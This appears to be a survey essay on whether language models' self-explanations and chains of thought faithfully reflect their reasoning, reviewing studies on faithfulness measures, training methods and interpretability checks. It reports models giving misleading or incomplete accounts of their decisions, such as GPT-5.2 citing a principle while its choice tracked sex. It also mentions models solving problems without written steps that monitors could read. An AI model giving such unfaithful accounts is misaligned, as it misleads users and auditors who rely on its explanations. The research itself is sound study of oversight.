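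Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They still want explanations to be faithful, since in their view "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They also propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This proposal is hard to reconcile with their warning, because a doctor can check a claim about a brain scan against the scan and then safely act on it, whatever led the model to its own answer. The warning applies better to people who cannot check the claims and accept the answer because the explanation sounds good.

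Model-written arguments can sway people even on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for both right and wrong answers to everyday questions. The arguments raised people's plausibility ratings of wrong answers by just under half a point on a five-point scale. They slightly lowered the ratings of right answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. However, GPT-4o was arguing for answers it had been assigned, not explaining its own.

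In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check the answers they were given. The researchers showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and the table gives the results for three of the groups.

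| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The increase from 54.2% to 58.0% is too small to establish that one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the explanation afterwards. They said the same of DeepSeek R1's own written reasoning in only 56.5% of cases.

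The two-sided explanations also came from that other model, so, like the one-sided ones, they were not an account of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. If their apparent benefit holds up in a larger study, it probably comes from giving people reasons to doubt the answer.

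## The research the paper called for and its results

Agarwal and colleagues called for reliable measures of faithfulness and for methods to raise it. They suggested fine-tuning (further training) on data from high-stakes fields such as medicine, putting examples of faithful explanations in the prompt, and using mechanistic interpretability, which traces an answer to the parts of the model that produced it. Their own group soon tried versions of these methods, with little success. Later researchers did better by measuring what had influenced a model's answer and then training the model to report it, but the improvement often did not extend to kinds of influence left out of the training.

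### The Harvard group's own attempt

In June 2024, four months after the position paper, Ley and colleagues, including Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They used algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions (LogiQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They scored each chain of thought by early answering, so a high score means the model's answer depended on its written steps.

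They first put worked examples from the models' own chains of thought in the prompt, chosen either at random or for their high scores. On LogiQA, high-scoring examples raised GPT-3.5's faithfulness from 0.40 to 0.47 and its accuracy from 0.47 to 0.54. GPT-4's faithfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 0.04 to 0.11 at best, but its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Llama's faithfulness changed by at most 0.04. Ley and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt cannot produce faithful reasoning without lowering accuracy. This seems too strong given the GPT-3.5 result, although the accuracy figures are uncertain by about 0.05.

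They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama. These are the results on LogiQA:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 faithfulness | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Llama faithfulness | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| The model's own chains | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Its highest-scoring chains | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

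GPT-3.5's score rose to 0.51 after training on faithful chains, but it reached 0.49 after training on its own unselected chains, so choosing the faithful ones added almost nothing. Llama scored highest after training on answers without explanations, so a higher score probably did not always mean a more faithful explanation. That training may have only changed what Llama answers when it is given no steps. On the algebra problems, no kind of fine-tuning moved GPT-3.5's faithfulness far from its original 0.64.

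Ley and colleagues report that fine-tuning for faithfulness lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 20%. Judging by their tables, they were probably comparing this with the Llama version trained on bare answers, which got 75% of the questions right. Training on the highest-scoring chains raised Llama's faithfulness from 0.23 to 0.31 and left its accuracy at 55%, about the same as the 56% before fine-tuning. So training on these chains barely lowered the model's accuracy, but it didn't produce the gain that training on bare answers did.

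Their remaining method, activation editing, changes a model's internal signals, or activations, while it writes. They applied it to Llama's attention heads, components that pass information between words. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a chain would score above the median. They then took the two, four or eight most promising heads and pushed their output in the direction that the classifier associated with faithfulness:

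new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the push. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both AQuA and TruthfulQA, and the best settings differed between datasets. One possible reason is that a classifier can learn to detect something that merely correlates with high scores, such as the question's difficulty.

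GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models but had the lowest faithfulness scores: 0.49 on AQuA, 0.21 on LogiQA and 0.04 on TruthfulQA. Ley and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, but the measure explains much of the result. A model that is at least 96% sure of its final answer throughout cannot score above 0.04, however accurately its steps describe its reasoning. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this for TruthfulQA, where GPT-4 did equally well with and without a chain of thought. The problem grows as models improve. In UK AI Security Institute tests described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

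Early answering is also a questionable way to choose training examples. It favours questions on which the model needed its steps, so it may teach a model to rely on written reasoning. But it does not teach the model to mention a hidden influence, such as a series of examples in the prompt that are all answered (A).

### Fine-tuning on medical questions

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned the same three models on several sets of questions, including one from American medical licensing exams. Ley and colleagues had not used medical data. For the medical questions, Lobo and colleagues trained the models on answers without reasoning steps. They then cut the models' chains short, replaced later steps with dots or reworded them, and checked how often the answer stayed the same.

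Training on the American exam questions generally made Llama's chains less faithful, because the model more often reached the same answer when given only part of its reasoning. The two GPT models hardly changed. In one example, a man who wears contact lenses has a painful eye and blurry vision. The fine-tuned Llama repeated, in almost the same words at each step, that his complaint was serious and needed immediate attention. Steps like these can't help with a diagnosis, so a lower score may mean that the reasoning has become useless rather than that the model is concealing anything.

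The original Llama's chain of thought was more convincing but hardly more reliable. It described an ulcer in a photograph, which a text-only model could not have processed, and gave reasons for herpes simplex, but the final answer was herpes zoster.

Lobo and colleagues did not train on faithful explanations, so they did not test quite what the position paper proposed. Their result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers alone may make a small model worse at explaining those answers.

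### Training models to report what influenced them

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got better results by building the training explanations from tests of the model's behaviour. Take the text "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative. They blanked out one word at a time and calculated each word's influence:

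influence = probability of "negative" with the word − probability without it

If "hate" had the largest influence, they trained the model to name "hate" as the most important word. They built counterfactual explanations in a similar way, by replacing "hate" with "love". In another format, the model had to rewrite the text with the key word blanked out.

Doi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open model. An explanation passed their test if editing the text as it indicated changed the model's answer. On social media posts, training raised the larger model's pass rate from 14.0% to 25.5% for token-importance explanations and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Pass rates rose in 15 of 18 cases across both models, three tasks and three formats.

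The trained model's pass rate of 25.5% was probably close to the best possible with one word, because often no single word decides the answer. Even the words that Doi and colleagues had identified by measurement passed only 30.4% of the time.

Some of the improvement carried over to other explanation formats and tasks. Training on token-importance explanations for social media posts also improved counterfactual explanations, and raised pass rates on two other tasks by 4 and 7 percentage points. Models trained on the other two formats struggled with new tasks.

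Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to extend the idea to free-text explanations. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model might answer instead that Jordan wants to take credit. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" when the word changed the answer, or leaves it out when the word made no difference. Otherwise it gets 0. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the inserted word would average only 0.5.

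After this training, phi-CCT scores rose from near zero. For inserted words, they reached 0.536 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 in Qwen3 8B, another small open model. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they reached 0.664 and 0.607 respectively.

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model learns from correct answers, to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But the models did not learn to disclose the influence they had learned to detect, and when they explained a decision, they often said that the word had not affected it. For hints, the paper reports the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error.

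The skill transferred poorly between kinds of influence. Llama scored only 0.178 on hints after reinforcement learning on inserted words, and training on hints did not help in the same way with inserted words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. This is a serious limitation for cases like the epilepsy prediction, because a developer would have to suspect that the weekday of an appointment mattered before training the model to disclose it.

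Some of the gain may also be an artefact. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels as the model changed, so the model's decisions may have shifted towards matching the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, and nobody rated their plausibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations became less plausible as they became more faithful.

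### Comparing an explanation with the computation

The training methods of Doi's and Cheah's groups infer a model's reasons from how its answers change, whereas mechanistic interpretability examines the computation directly. In activation patching, for example, a researcher changes the activations at a chosen point in the network and records whether the output changes. If it does, that point can influence the output.

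*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) taught models to describe the results of such experiments in words. A typical question is how the output would change if the researcher added a particular feature (a pattern of activations) at a given layer. Other questions are about removing part of the input. On these, Llama 3.1 8B described the result exactly right 63.8% of the time after training, up from 8.1% before. It scored 58.1% when describing Qwen3 8B instead of itself. The difference may mean that Llama has some access to its own workings, though Qwen may simply be harder to predict.

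A model that can predict the results of these experiments might still give misleading reasons in ordinary use. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) therefore starts from the chain of thought. For selected words in the chain, it builds a graph that links the input to internal features and then to the output. The weight of each link is the source feature's activation multiplied by its influence on the target.

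Suppose the film program writes that "boring" decided its label, but the graph traces the label to a feature for short texts. This mismatch would suggest that the explanation is unfaithful, even if nobody had thought to test the review's length. However, the graph describes a replacement network that approximates the original model in a more readable form, so a mismatch could also mean that the approximation is poor.

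### Useful but incomplete explanations

Measures that use only a model's answers remain necessary for models with private internals. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, argues that tests with planted hints become less informative as models learn to resist the hints. It proposes a measure based on simulatability instead. An observer predicts how a model will answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

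NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the improvement is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. An explanation that makes predictions worse gets a negative score. Comparing accuracy with and without the explanation matters because an observer can often predict a model well without one. Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of simulatability measured accuracy only with the explanation.

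Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from real datasets about subjects such as patients and employees, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

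In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. But misleading explanations did not generally centre on sensitive traits. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference. This pattern fits the idea that models have difficulty describing complicated judgments better than the idea that they are trying to hide bias.

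Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, so almost nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. Much of that benefit may come from knowing how any competent model would approach the question, which a merely plausible explanation could also convey.

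Herrewijnen and colleagues raise another problem for measures that compare a model's answers. Models can respond differently to the same input, so an unexpected answer does not always mean that the explanation was unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness would limit even a perfect observer to an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were both about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

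Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, used a stricter standard and reached a more negative result. They asked whether explanations are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough information to account for the model's answers. They gave the model its own explanation and had it write other inputs that could have the same explanation. The model then answered these new inputs, and they compared those answers with its answers to the original input.

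Suppose the film program labels a review negative and gives as its explanation that the review calls the film boring. It might then write another review that fits this explanation, such as "The first hour was boring, but the ending was superb." If it labels this one positive, its explanation was insufficient, because something besides "boring" must have mattered.

The result depends on which alternative inputs the test includes. The word "boring" may almost always determine the label of a one-line review, but not of a long one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another whenever inputs that fit it can lead to different answers. Letting the model write the alternatives should make its explanations more likely to pass, since the model itself selects which inputs fit them. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient,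 and sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

This is compatible with the gains Mayne and colleagues found. An explanation that raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79% is useful, but the observer still gets 21% of the predictions wrong. That may be good enough for a user who wants a rough idea of how a model treats similar cases, but it isn't for an auditor who needs to rule out an influence the explanation omits.
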